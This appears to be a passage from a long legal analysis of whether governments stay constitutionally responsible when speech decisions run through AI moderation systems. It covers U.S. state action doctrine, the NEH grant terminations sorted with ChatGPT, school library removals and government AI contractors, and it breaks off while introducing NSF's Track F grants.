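# Does routing speech decisions through AI systems shift legal responsibility away from governments?

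## Who is bound by free speech law, and where a government can enter an automated decision

In the United States, the First Amendment bars Congress, the states and their officials from suppressing speech, but it does not bind private companies. Private companies make most of the decisions about what people can post and read online, and they now use AI systems to make a large share of those decisions. This work, called content moderation, involves deciding whether to remove a piece of content, hide it, rank it lower, label it or leave it up.

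The legal difficulty starts when an official has had some part in what the system did. Suppose a health official complains to a platform about posts claiming that a vaccine is unsafe, and the company makes its moderation system stricter. Some weeks later, a user posts such a claim, and the platform's model scores it as likely misinformation and removes it within a second. No official or employee sees the post. The user blames the government, the official blames the company, and the company points to its own rules. Whether the user has a constitutional claim, and against whom, depends on when the law treats conduct as the government's own. American lawyers call such conduct state action, and they call assigning one party's act to another attribution.

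### Private companies under the First Amendment

The leading recent authority on who counts as the government is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Manhattan Cmty. Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York State requires cable operators to set aside channels that the public can use for free, first come, first served. New York City had chosen a private nonprofit, the Manhattan Neighborhood Network (MNN), to run those channels in Manhattan. Two producers, DeeDee Halleck and Jesus Papoleto Melendez, made a film about MNN's alleged neglect of East Harlem. MNN showed the film and received complaints about it. After a further quarrel with the producers, MNN suspended them from all its services. They sued, alleging that MNN had restricted them because of the film's content.

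The Court held, by five votes to four, that MNN was a private actor, so the First Amendment did not stop it from excluding anyone. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that a private body becomes a state actor in a few circumstances: when it performs a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed, when the government compels it to take a particular action, or when the government acts jointly with it. The producers relied mainly on the first of these, the public function test, which almost no private body passes. *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, notes that the precedents cover little beyond running elections and company towns. Hosting other people's speech does not qualify. Kavanaugh gave the examples of grocery stores with community bulletin boards and comedy clubs with open mic nights, in a passage reproduced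 in *Private Publishers Aren't State Actors* (2019) on Eric Goldman's law blog. It made no difference that the state required the channels and the city chose who ran them.

This reasoning treats a social media company like a very large bulletin board. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, thought the majority had shown governments how to escape their obligations, since a city could set up a forum for speech and then hand it to someone the Constitution does not bind. The Harvard comment extends the worry to the internet, where governments often get speech removed by pressuring the companies that carry it, a practice known as collateral censorship. The comment argues that if *Halleck* means only government property can be a public forum, such censorship may escape the Constitution altogether. That reading goes further than the opinion, because compulsion and joint action are still on Kavanaugh's list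 and the case tested neither.

Companies also have speech rights that they can assert against the government. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms could moderate posts, and industry trade associations challenged both. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the cases back because neither court of appeals had considered the full range of services the laws might cover. Justice Kagan's majority opinion still explained how the First Amendment applies to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. She wrote that choosing which posts to include and how to order them is expressive activity, much like editing a newspaper's opinion page, even if the platforms accept nearly everything. She also wrote that Texas could not justify its law as a way to correct the balance of views on the platforms, because a state may not alter a private speaker's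 choices to suit its own idea of balance.

So a user whose post the company removes cannot invoke the First Amendment against the company, but the company may be able to invoke it against a state that orders the post restored. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (Mei, 2026) concludes broadly from these cases that laws that compel, forbid or restructure moderation are presumptively unconstitutional. Kagan was more careful, and said that many regulatory interests unrelated to suppressing speech could still support a law. Even so, a government that finds it hard to legislate openly has an obvious reason to approach companies privately instead.

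The protection has limits that matter for AI. Only five justices joined the passage applying these principles to the two feeds, and they did so on an incomplete record. Kagan set aside feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do, with no content standards behind them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* that the majority found only the removal or downranking of posts that break a platform's own guidelines to be unquestionably expressive. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority in full, wrote separately that if people decide to exclude a message and build an algorithm to find and delete it, the First Amendment protects their choice even when no person is involved in the deleting. She left open whether any human has chosen to exclude a particular view when a platform's owners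 simply tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a large language model decides what is hateful.

Her doubt is about the company's protection from regulation. A removal that expresses nobody's view can fall outside the company's editorial rights and still be entirely private rather than the government's, as a spam filter's mistakes presumably are.

### Suing the official and suing the company

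The user with the missing post might bring two claims. The first, against the official, is that the government broke the law. The second, against the company, is that it became a state actor, so the user can sue it as though it were the government. Courts and commentators often discuss these claims together, but one can succeed when the other fails.

Suppose the health official had written that the company must make its filter stricter or expect an investigation. That is coercion, meaning pressure that the company can reasonably understand as a threat of punishment or other harm. The threat is itself a government act, so a claim against the official does not require showing that the company is a state actor. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), for example, the Supreme Court let the National Rifle Association proceed against a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop it, though it had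 not sued the insurers. A private company can also be a state actor when no government official has broken the law. The private owner of a company town, for example, is responsible for its own censorship even if no official asked for it.

The company in the example is also a victim. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes this point in *Online Platforms and the Wall of Separation Between Government and Private Action* (2024), which calls suing the coerced target "misguided". It cites an August 2024 ruling in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected a claim by the group Children's Health Defense that Facebook had violated the First Amendment by removing its content. The judges suggested, but did not hold, that the proper defendant in a coercion case is probably the official responsible. They were not deciding a case in which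 they had found an official liable and let the company go.

Part of the confusion comes from the fact that coercion matters to both claims. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) the Supreme Court said that a state is normally responsible for a private decision only if it used coercive power or gave such significant encouragement that the law must treat the choice as the state's. Murray, in *Beyond Coercion*, takes this as the test for whether the First Amendment applies at all when officials lean on platforms: coercion turns the private restriction into state action, and persuasion leaves users without recourse. As an account of attribution that is fair enough. But it makes the user's case against the official look as if it hangs on the legal status of the company, when the official's threat is open to challenge in its own right. (The user must still show that the threat led to the removal, which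 is where the plaintiffs failed in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024).)

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has proposed that the company should be liable as well only if the user shows three things: the government replaced the company's editorial policy with its own, the company willingly gave up control over applying that policy to the specific speech in question, and the user has no remedy against the government. EFF urged the Ninth Circuit to apply this test in two cases where users had sued both Twitter and government officials. In one of them, *Huber v. Biden*, EFF stressed that the user had not alleged that the government ever read the tweet at issue.

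The proposal does not address AI moderation, and automation would make its conditions harder to meet than they look. When a model applies a general rule to millions of posts, no official reads the individual post and no employee hands over the decision about it. The second condition would then almost never hold, even if the government had dictated the rule. That may be acceptable if users can really sue the government instead, but otherwise nobody would be legally responsible for the removal.

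The choice of defendant also affects what the user can win. If a court finds only the official at fault, it can forbid further threats, but it has no First Amendment basis for ordering the company to restore the post. After *Moody*, the company could also object that such an order violates its own free speech rights.

### From a written policy to a removed post

Both claims depend on what the official influenced. An automated system has several parts that an official could influence, and the vaccine post passes through most of them.

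The first point where a government can enter an automated decision is the written policy. Facebook's Community Standards and YouTube's Community Guidelines, as the Supreme Court described them, list what the companies prohibit or discourage, including misinformation on certain topics. A government can pass a law that requires a ban on some category of speech. If it is the customer, it can write the policy into a contract. An official can also argue that a particular claim is false and persuade the company to add it to the list, which is ordinary advocacy as long as no threat comes with it.

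Engineers then have to turn the policy into something a machine can apply. A classifier, which is a model that gives content a score or label, learns from training data, meaning examples that people have already marked as breaking or following the rule. A large language model can instead work from a prompt, a written instruction that sets out the policy. Whoever supplies the examples or drafts the prompt settles much of what the policy means in practice. "Vaccine misinformation" will cover one set of posts if the examples come from a health ministry's list of false claims and a different set if they come from independent reviewers. If an official contributed a sentence to a prompt, it can still be read later, provided the company keeps old versions. If the official supplied training examples instead, the classifier retains only their slight influence on a great many numerical weights.

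When the post arrives, the model gives it a score, such as 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. An official has little direct influence on a single score unless a government agency runs the model, although a company can design its system so that a report from an agency raises the score.

The system acts on a post only if its score is above a threshold, and choosing that threshold is a business decision about which mistakes to tolerate. In an invented example, a platform scores a million posts, of which 10,000 break the rule. With the threshold at 0.9, the system removes 6,000 posts, 300 of them by mistake. At 0.7 it removes 12,000, including 3,500 by mistake. The lower threshold therefore catches 2,800 more posts that break the rule, but also removes 3,200 more that don't. The vaccine post, which scored 0.8, is removed only at the lower threshold. An official's general demand that the company "do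 more" can lead it to lower the threshold, even if the official mentions no particular post and doesn't know that a threshold exists.

The system may then delete the post, rank it lower or attach a warning. A government can intervene at this step by requiring one of these actions by law or asking for it informally. Companies leave so much of this work to software because of the volume involved. According to figures in *Moody*, Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech from its News Feed in one quarter of 2021.

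Some posts go to a human reviewer, typically because they scored near the threshold or someone reported them. Government officials can also report posts, and a company may review theirs first. A law can instead make human review impractical by setting a very short deadline. A company has a better claim to have exercised its own judgment if the reviewer assesses the post afresh, but human review adds very little to that claim if the reviewer accepts every model recommendation.

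Finally, the user can appeal, if the company allows it or the law requires it. A government may intervene on the user's side at this stage. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's 2022 regulation on how online services handle illegal content, moderation and systemic risk, requires platforms to offer an internal appeal. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026) reports that users filed 165 million internal appeals in roughly the first two years, and that 30% of them, about 50 million, led to a reversal. This percentage doesn't measure the overall error rate, because people appeal the decisions they think are wrong.

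The DSA also provides the best available count of decisions made without a person. Platforms must file a statement of reasons when they restrict content, and the European Commission publishes these statements in its DSA Transparency Database. In September 2026, the database's front page showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days. It listed 43% of the decisions as fully automated, or about nine million a day.

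The 43% figure is a poor guide to how platforms treat political argument. A few marketplaces dominate the database, as the independent site *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons* notes, and Google Shopping alone delisted hundreds of millions of products in a month. The figure also leaves out a good deal of machine involvement. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), a study of moderation during an election, explains that the database records automated detection and automated decision in separate fields, so a post that software found and a person then removed need not count as fully automated.

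The EU's counterpart to the First Amendment is Article 11 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and it binds member states when they apply EU law.

In both the United States and Europe, a government can be involved in an automated decision in five ways. It can run the AI system itself, pay a private company to build or run one, press a company to change what its system allows, flag particular content for the company's system to assess, or pass a law that companies can obey only by filtering automatically. An agency that runs the system may control everything from the policy to the appeal. A flag usually affects only the score or the review queue, while informal pressure tends to affect the policy or the threshold.

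## When a government agency uses the AI itself

When an agency runs the AI system and acts on the results, the decision should be easy to attribute to the government, because the agency acts directly rather than through a private company. The U.S. government still contested attribution in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which a federal district court in New York decided on May 7, 2026. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that helps pay for books, archives, exhibitions and documentaries. In April 2025, the government ended more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million, after an official used ChatGPT to sort them. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon held that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal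 protection, and that the officials responsible had no legal power to end the grants.

### How ChatGPT came to sort humanities grants

NEH normally chooses its grants slowly. Outside experts review each proposal, staff make recommendations, a council of private citizens advises, and the chair decides. One senior official with roughly two decades at the agency could recall only a couple of terminated grants, and in those cases the recipients had broken the grant terms.

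In January 2025 President Trump signed executive orders telling agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) and "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. The American Historical Association's *Statement of undisputed material facts* (2026), a court filing for the plaintiffs, gives the example of a book about Black and Indigenous farmers in the rural Midwest, which staff rated "high" because it discussed racial discrimination and the taking of land.

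In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body inside the Executive Office of the President, took over the review. Neither had worked in government or administered grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and made lists headed "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He then used ChatGPT to look for DEI connections in grants that the staff had marked as not applicable.

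Fox pasted each grant's short description from an NEH spreadsheet into ChatGPT and used the same prompt every time: "Does the following relate at all to DEI ..." He gave ChatGPT no definition of DEI and testified that he did not know how it interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

"Relate at all" is a very broad test, and ChatGPT answered yes for some surprising projects, including a scholarly edition of the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and the digitizing of old Boston Pops broadcasts. It also answered yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans but no for a war-literature program for veterans in West Texas, explaining that the West Texas program focused on veterans.

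Fox merged these answers with the staff ratings and sent the lists to NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, who did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. McDonald replied on April 1 that projects with no evident DEI component should keep their funding, but he conceded to Fox that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then sent the termination letters from an email address outside NEH, typing McDonald's name at the bottom. According to the American Historical Association's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), 97% of NEH's active grants had been terminated 22 days after DOGE arrived.

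McMahon found that the government had flagged 1,057 grants as related to DEI and ended them for that reason alone. The final lists combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings, so this figure is not a count of decisions ChatGPT made by itself. The government ended the remaining grants because the Biden administration had awarded them, which McMahon held to be unconstitutional discrimination based on political association.

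The public might never have learned about the prompt. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, and none of them mentioned AI. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more. Those documents and sworn testimony revealed how Fox had used ChatGPT.

### Why the court treated ChatGPT's answers as the government's own

Viewpoint discrimination means treating speech differently because of the opinion it expresses, and American courts presume it unconstitutional. It can occur in funding too. A scholar has no right to a grant, but the government may not take one away because it dislikes the scholar's views.

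McMahon understood the government to be arguing that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. She compared this to a comedian's old line about the devil having made her do it, and to lawyers who blame ChatGPT for the invented cases in their briefs. She rejected the argument because officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers without meaningful review. Fox had called the answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not name one grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. McMahon concluded that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

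That rule is broad, but the facts made it easy to apply. In the passages she quoted from its brief, the government described ChatGPT as an aid that helped Fox bring out the context of each grant, which is closer to crediting the decisions to Fox than to ChatGPT. Fox also testified that he agreed with several of the answers, including the one that flagged a documentary about Jewish women's slave labor during the Holocaust. The government had conceded in another filing that it ended grants because of their perceived relation to DEI. Given these admissions, McMahon could probably have ruled the same way without discussing AI. A case in which the official disowned the AI's reasoning would be harder.

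ChatGPT's mistakes did not help the government either. McMahon relied on *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), in which a city demoted a police officer because it mistakenly believed he was supporting a candidate for mayor. The Supreme Court held that he could sue, because the city's reason for acting mattered more than whether it had its facts right. The same reasoning applies to the Boston Pops recordings. If an agency sets out to defund a viewpoint, it can't defend itself by showing that its software was bad at recognizing that viewpoint.

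The equal protection ruling goes further. Fox's prompt did not mention race or sex, but hundreds of ChatGPT's explanations relied on such traits. It flagged a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an episode of anti-Black violence during Reconstruction, because the event had affected Black civil rights. McMahon treated these explanations as explicit racial classifications by the government, and noted that Fox had done nothing to prevent them. On this reasoning an agency can be responsible for a reason that only the model supplied. (Fox had endorsed the Colfax explanation under oath, so again the court did not have to deal with an official who rejected it.)

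### The missing legal authority, and the appeal

McMahon also held that the terminations were *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the officials' legal powers. Congress gave authority over NEH grants to the agency's chair, not to DOGE, and an executive order could not give DOGE that authority. McDonald's name on the letters did not make the terminations lawful, because the evidence showed that DOGE had made the decisions and overruled him.

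This holding would have been the same if Fox had carefully read every application. It would not have applied if NEH's own chair had written the prompt and chosen the grants, though the First Amendment violation would have remained. A future agency could therefore avoid this part of the ruling by having the right official use the chatbot.

McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination letters and barred it from ending the same grants again on similar grounds, but she did not order it to pay the money immediately. The government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, on July 6, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The case was still pending in late August. By then McMahon had also ordered the government to hold back 2.5% of the grant money for a possible award to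 the plaintiffs' lawyers. The plaintiffs have a separate appeal over the closing of NEH offices and programs. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) listed that appeal for argument on May 29.

The Second Circuit may never rule on responsibility for ChatGPT's output, because it could set aside the judgment on jurisdictional grounds. Claims for money owed under a federal contract belong in a specialized court, the Court of Federal Claims, and in 2025 the Supreme Court issued two emergency orders that steered some disputes over canceled grants toward that court. McMahon reasoned that constitutional claims are different. Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reported that government lawyers concentrated on the jurisdictional argument in their appeal over Harvard's research funding.

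Judges also disagree about whether cutting DEI grants is viewpoint discrimination. McMahon followed the Ninth Circuit, which said in *Thakur v. Trump* (2025) that DEI conveys a viewpoint. Seventh Circuit judges sounded doubtful when an Illinois nonprofit challenged cuts to its education grants, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts*. But that disagreement is about whether the government broke the law, so McMahon's reasoning about attribution would stand even if the government won on that point.

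### If a vendor had set the criterion, or staff had checked the answers

Suppose NEH had instead bought software that gives each grant a "risk score", using a definition of risk that the vendor keeps secret. The officials would not have written a prompt or set a criterion. They would still have chosen the tool and ended grants because of its scores, so under McMahon's rule about adoption the terminations would remain the government's acts. (Whether the vendor would be liable as well is a separate matter.)

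The grantees would struggle to prove motive. They would have to show that the government acted because of their viewpoint, and an official who honestly believed that the score measured financial risk would not have done so. They would need evidence that officials knew what the score was tracking, or kept using it after they found out. So an agency that buys its criterion from someone else remains responsible for the decision, but it may escape liability for viewpoint discrimination. This seems to be the most serious gap in the ruling. The problem was already present to a small degree in the NEH case, because Fox left DEI undefined and the model had to supply a meaning. His purpose was obvious only because he had named the target in the prompt.

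Human review would have made only a limited difference. If staff had read all of ChatGPT's answers and rejected one in five, the government could have denied that it adopted the answers wholesale, but the other four-fifths of the grantees would still have lost their money because of a perceived link to DEI. When a person carefully applies an unlawful criterion, the government's responsibility becomes clearer. McMahon criticized the NEH staff's own ratings, made without ChatGPT, as part of the same unconstitutional purpose.

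Review helps if the reviewers apply a different, lawful criterion, such as whether the recipient has broken the terms of the grant. Under *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a public body can defeat a First Amendment claim by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway for a permissible reason. Notes from a real review would be good evidence that it would have. The reviewers must also have the power to overrule the people operating the AI, which McDonald did not have.

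The ruling concerns grants, and the government has more freedom when it spends money than when it censors. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government fund family planning services while excluding abortion counseling. McMahon distinguished that case because Congress itself had restricted the family planning money, but had told NEH to support work on minority and tribal cultures. She also stressed that NEH had already awarded these grants, and accepted that a new administration may favor different projects in the future. An agency could probably still use ChatGPT to sort new applications by subject if its priorities are lawful.

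With posts on a private platform, the government would find it much harder to justify suppressing an opinion, but the user would also find it much harder to show that the government had suppressed it. McMahon's rule covers classifications that the government adopts in its own official actions, such as when an agency removes comments from its own page. A company's deletion of a post does not become an official action just because an official is pleased with the result.

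### Automated filters on government pages

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, used Facebook's and Instagram's keyword filters to hide comments on its pages containing words such as "animal", "testing" and "cruel". It said it was enforcing a rule against off-topic comments. Animal rights advocates sued, and the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia ruled for them in *PETA v. Tabak* (2024).

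The court treated the comment sections as a limited public forum, a space the government opens for discussion of particular subjects. The government may keep discussion there on topic, but its restrictions must be reasonable and neutral between viewpoints. The court found NIH's filter unreasonable because the agency often posted about research that used animals, so a comment about animal testing could easily be on topic, and a keyword list cannot take context into account. The judges added that the list restricted people who object to animal experiments the most.

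The social media company's software hid the comments, but the court judged NIH by the words it had put on the list, which is consistent with McMahon's approach. Unlike a grantee facing a secret risk score, the plaintiffs could win by showing that the filter was crude, without proving that NIH meant to silence them. A language model might be easier for an agency to defend than a keyword list, since it could compare a comment with the post above it, but the agency would still need a sensible definition of "off-topic".

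It is less obvious when a page belongs to the government. James Freed, the city manager of Port Huron, Michigan, posted about his family and his job on his Facebook page. He deleted comments by Kevin Lindke, a resident who disliked the city's response to the pandemic, and later blocked him. In *Lindke v. Freed* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that an official's social media activity is state action only if the official had actual authority to speak for the government on the matter and purported to use that authority in the relevant posts. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to apply this test.

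The test is easier to apply to deletions than to blocking. For each comment Freed deleted, a court can ask whether the post it appeared under was official. Blocking kept Lindke from commenting on any of Freed's posts, so the Court warned that officials who mix personal and official posts on one page expose themselves to greater liability. An AI filter that screens every comment on such a page would presumably create the same exposure.

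The terminations in the NEH case should count as state action even if DOGE had no authority over the grants. The government might cite *Lindke* to argue otherwise, because that case required actual authority for state action. But Freed may have been acting as a private citizen on his own page, while Fox was a federal employee using federal records to stop federal payments, which he could do only because of his position. The Supreme Court decided in *Home Telephone & Telegraph Co. v. Los Angeles* (1913) that officials who abuse their powers are still acting as the state, even if state law forbids what they do. Without this rule, a government could avoid the Constitution by breaking its own laws.

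### ChatGPT and school library books

Schools have used ChatGPT much as Fox did. In May 2023 Iowa passed a law requiring school libraries to exclude books that describe or depict a sex act. That summer the Mason City school district drew up a list of frequently challenged titles and asked ChatGPT whether each one contained a description or depiction of a sex act. The district removed the 19 titles for which ChatGPT answered yes, including Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. The assistant superintendent, Bridgette Exman, said staff could not feasibly read every book in time.

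The magazine *Popular Science* then asked ChatGPT a differently worded question about the same 19 books, and it listed only four as having explicit or sexual content. The result thus depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, which the district had chosen. Under McMahon's reasoning, the district is plainly responsible for the removals. However, it had a better defense than DOGE on the merits, because its criterion came from a state law and concerned sexual content rather than opinions.

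The lawsuits that followed in Iowa challenged the law, not the district's use of ChatGPT. The state argued that the books in a school library are government speech. In August 2024 the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Iowa, rejected that argument. It doubted that the public would see a library placing or removing books as the government speaking.

### The government speech defense

If Iowa's argument had succeeded, it would have been a far better defense than blaming the software. The First Amendment does not restrict government speech, meaning what the government itself says. A health agency, for example, can promote vaccination without giving equal space to opponents of vaccines. If a court accepts that a library's collection or a grant program is the government's own expression, officials can select by viewpoint, and using a model to do so makes little difference.

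To decide whether something is government speech, courts use three factors from *Shurtleff v. City of Boston* (2022): the history of the kind of expression involved, who the public is likely to think is speaking, and how far the government has shaped or controlled the message. Boston had let private groups raise flags outside city hall for years with almost no review, then refused a Christian flag. The Supreme Court held that the flags were not the city's speech, largely because the city had controlled their messages so little.

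McMahon applied these factors to NEH and found that they all indicated private speech. Congress had set up the agency to encourage independent scholarship. The public would attribute a book to its author, especially since NEH's terms have recipients state that their views are not necessarily the agency's. Recipients keep the copyright, while NEH gets a license to use the work but no right to control its content. McMahon cited a Rhode Island ruling about grants from the National Endowment for the Arts on the question of public perception. That ruling was before the First Circuit by June 2026, when free expression and writers' groups filed a brief there, according to the National Coalition Against Censorship's *NCAC Files Amicus Brief Challenging NEA Grant Restrictions* (2026).

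A recent public library case was more favorable to governments. Officials in Llano County, Texas, removed 17 books from the county's library, several of them about race or gender identity, and library users sued. In *Little v. Llano County* (2025), the full Fifth Circuit ruled for the county by ten votes to seven. The majority held that library users have no First Amendment right to receive particular books from a public library. Seven of the 17 judges also concluded that a library's choice of books is government speech, since a library, like a museum, expresses a judgment about what is worth having. That part lacked a majority, so it isn't binding precedent. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2025.

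The majority's holding may be enough to protect a library in Texas, Louisiana or Mississippi, the states the Fifth Circuit covers. A user there could lose even after proving that the library removed a book because of ChatGPT's answer.

Elsewhere, a government that relies on the speech defense has to claim the selection as its own, which is harder when no one has reviewed the AI's output. The plurality in *Llano County* compared librarians to curators, but an official who pastes 1,000 descriptions into a chatbot and accepts every answer exercises little of a curator's judgment. Justice Barrett's doubt in *Moody* about moderation left to a language model also applies here. The government could reply that it expressed its judgment when it wrote the criterion, but it could then hardly argue to the same court that ChatGPT was responsible for the classifications.

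## When a government pays a private company to build or run the system

At the NEH, a government official typed the prompt and sorted the answers. More often, agencies pay a company for an AI system, and the company's engineers make most of those choices. Someone who loses a post or a benefit because of such a system may find that no official wrote the rule or saw the result. The only visible link to the government may be the payment, which the Supreme Court has treated as a weak connection for more than forty years.

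### Why public money is not enough

*Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982) concerned a private school in Massachusetts for teenagers who had trouble in ordinary high schools. Public money made up at least 90% of its budget, and public authorities had sent it nearly all its students. The school fired a counselor and several teachers after disputes with its director, and they sued, claiming it had punished them for their speech. The Court ruled for the school. Chief Justice Burger compared it to a company that builds submarines or bridges for the government and stays private however much it depends on those contracts. Massachusetts regulated the school closely but had no part in the firings.

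The Court decided *Blum v. Yaretsky* on the same day. Patients in New York nursing homes sued state officials because doctors there had decided to move them to places with less care. The state licensed the homes, paid most of the patients' bills through Medicaid and adjusted its payments when a patient moved. The patients still lost, because the doctors had used their own medical judgment, under professional standards the state had not written.

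*Blum* is the more useful precedent for AI systems because the patients were suing the government over a private decision. The result depended largely on who had set the standard. Suppose a city pays a company for a classifier that finds "abusive" comments. If the company's staff decide what counts as abuse and label the training examples, the company resembles the doctors in *Blum*. If the contract supplies a definition and city employees label the examples, the comparison fails, because the model then applies the city's standard to every comment. The two systems could cost the same and look identical to the people whose comments are removed.

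### When a contractor does count as the government

A state cannot escape a constitutional duty by hiring someone else to perform it. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), West, a North Carolina prisoner, sued Atkins, a private surgeon who held clinics at the prison hospital under a part-time contract, for not scheduling the operation West needed on his torn Achilles tendon. The Supreme Court held unanimously that Atkins had acted for the state. It reasoned that the Constitution obliges prisons to provide medical care, North Carolina had given that job to Atkins, and West could not go to another doctor.

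A company that screens prisoners' mail with a language model would probably fall under *West*, because prisoners have some constitutional protection against arbitrary censorship of their letters and can't choose another mail service. Most content moderation is different because governments seldom have a duty to provide people with a place to speak. In a footnote in *Halleck*, Kavanaugh distinguished *West* because the government had no constitutional obligation to operate public access channels.

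A company can also be part of the government because the government created and controls it. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, refused to let the artist Michael Lebron use a billboard he had rented in New York's Penn Station for a display attacking the Coors brewing family's politics. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment bound Amtrak, even though Congress had declared in the law creating it that it was not a government agency. Congress had set Amtrak up by special law to pursue government goals, and the government kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. A minority shareholding would not meet this test. For example, the U.S. government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 but did not take a seat on its board.

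*Brentwood Academy v. Tennessee Secondary School Athletic Association* (2001) covers organizations that the government didn't create but has thoroughly mixed itself into. The association, which regulated high school sports, was nominally private. But public schools made up 84% of its members, their officials ran it, and members of the state board of education sat on its governing bodies. By five votes to four, the Court held that this "entwinement" made the association a state actor. (The association later won on the speech claim itself, so the school had established only that the First Amendment applied.)

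An AI vendor with thousands of private customers would rarely meet either test. A shared body that kept a list of banned content for several platforms would come closer if most of its members were public officials.

### Whether the government may hand over the power at all

The private nondelegation doctrine concerns whether the government may give a private party the power to do the work in the first place. If it may not, a court strikes down the arrangement, whether or not the private party has violated anyone's rights.

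The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had allowed the largest coal producers, together with a majority of miners, to set binding hours and wages for the rest of the industry. The Court found this worse than delegating power to officials, who are presumably disinterested, because it let some businesses regulate their competitors.

The modern rule is much easier to satisfy. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telecommunications companies to subsidize service in rural areas, schools and libraries. A private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, projects how much money the program will need, and the FCC uses the projections to set the rate. The challengers argued that the FCC merely approved the nonprofit's figures. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement 6–3 because the nonprofit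 works under the FCC's rules and the FCC keeps the power to make the final decision.

An agency that buys an AI system can usually meet that standard. An official who is allowed to reject the vendor's scores has kept the final decision, perhaps even if the official never rejects one. A lack of review counted against the government in the NEH case, but it might have no bearing on whether a delegation is lawful. The agency would be responsible for the output but free to keep using the system.

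A contract that let the vendor write the rule, change it without notice and apply it automatically would be more vulnerable to challenge, though the vendor would still not be regulating its competitors as the coal producers were. But a plaintiff who proves that a company is really the government loses the complaint about private delegation. In *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), freight railroads objected that Congress had given Amtrak, a private company, a share in regulating them, and the Court held that Amtrak was governmental for this purpose too.

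Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, want a far stricter rule. They argue that allocating benefits and assessing criminal risk are acts of governing, and that any AI system performing them needs authorization from the people subject to it, through bodies that can also refuse. They draw on early modern Protestant political thought as well as American law. Their objection that agencies deploy such systems without legislation or public consent is serious, but current doctrine does not give a tenants' council or a city a general right to refuse an algorithm.

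### A contractor that moderates an agency's page

Suppose a city hires a company to moderate comments on the city's website. The company installs its standard toxicity filter, which hides several posts accusing the police of brutality. Nobody at the city has looked at the filter's settings.

The user's best claim is against the city. The city owns the forum and hired the company to exclude people from it, so the company is acting as the city's agent. *PETA v. Tabak*, in which NIH was held responsible for a filter that ran on Facebook's software, supports this. Accepting the vendor's default threshold is also a choice, and the user could challenge it as unreasonable, as the plaintiffs in that case challenged NIH's filter.

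A claim against the company is less certain. *West* fits poorly as a precedent because the city had no duty to open a comment section. Once the city opened one, though, it had a duty not to discriminate by viewpoint there, and the company has taken over the work of complying. Joint action looks like the better argument if the city and the company cooperate from day to day. Some scholars would go further and treat AI vendors as state actors when their systems make an agency's decisions.

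The result changes if the city closes its comment section and pays the company to host discussion on the company's own site, even though residents may notice no difference except the web address. The city no longer owns the forum, and if it also lets the company set the rules, the case looks much like *Halleck*.

### Grants for tools that platforms may adopt: NSF's Track F

With a grant, the government is less directly involved. It pays for a tool, and platforms that have no contract with the government decide whether to use it.

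The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, ran such a program under the name Track F, "Trust and Authenticity in Communication Systems". In 2021 it gave twelve teams up to $750,000 each, and in 2022 it gave six of them up to $5 million more each. The total was at most $39 million.

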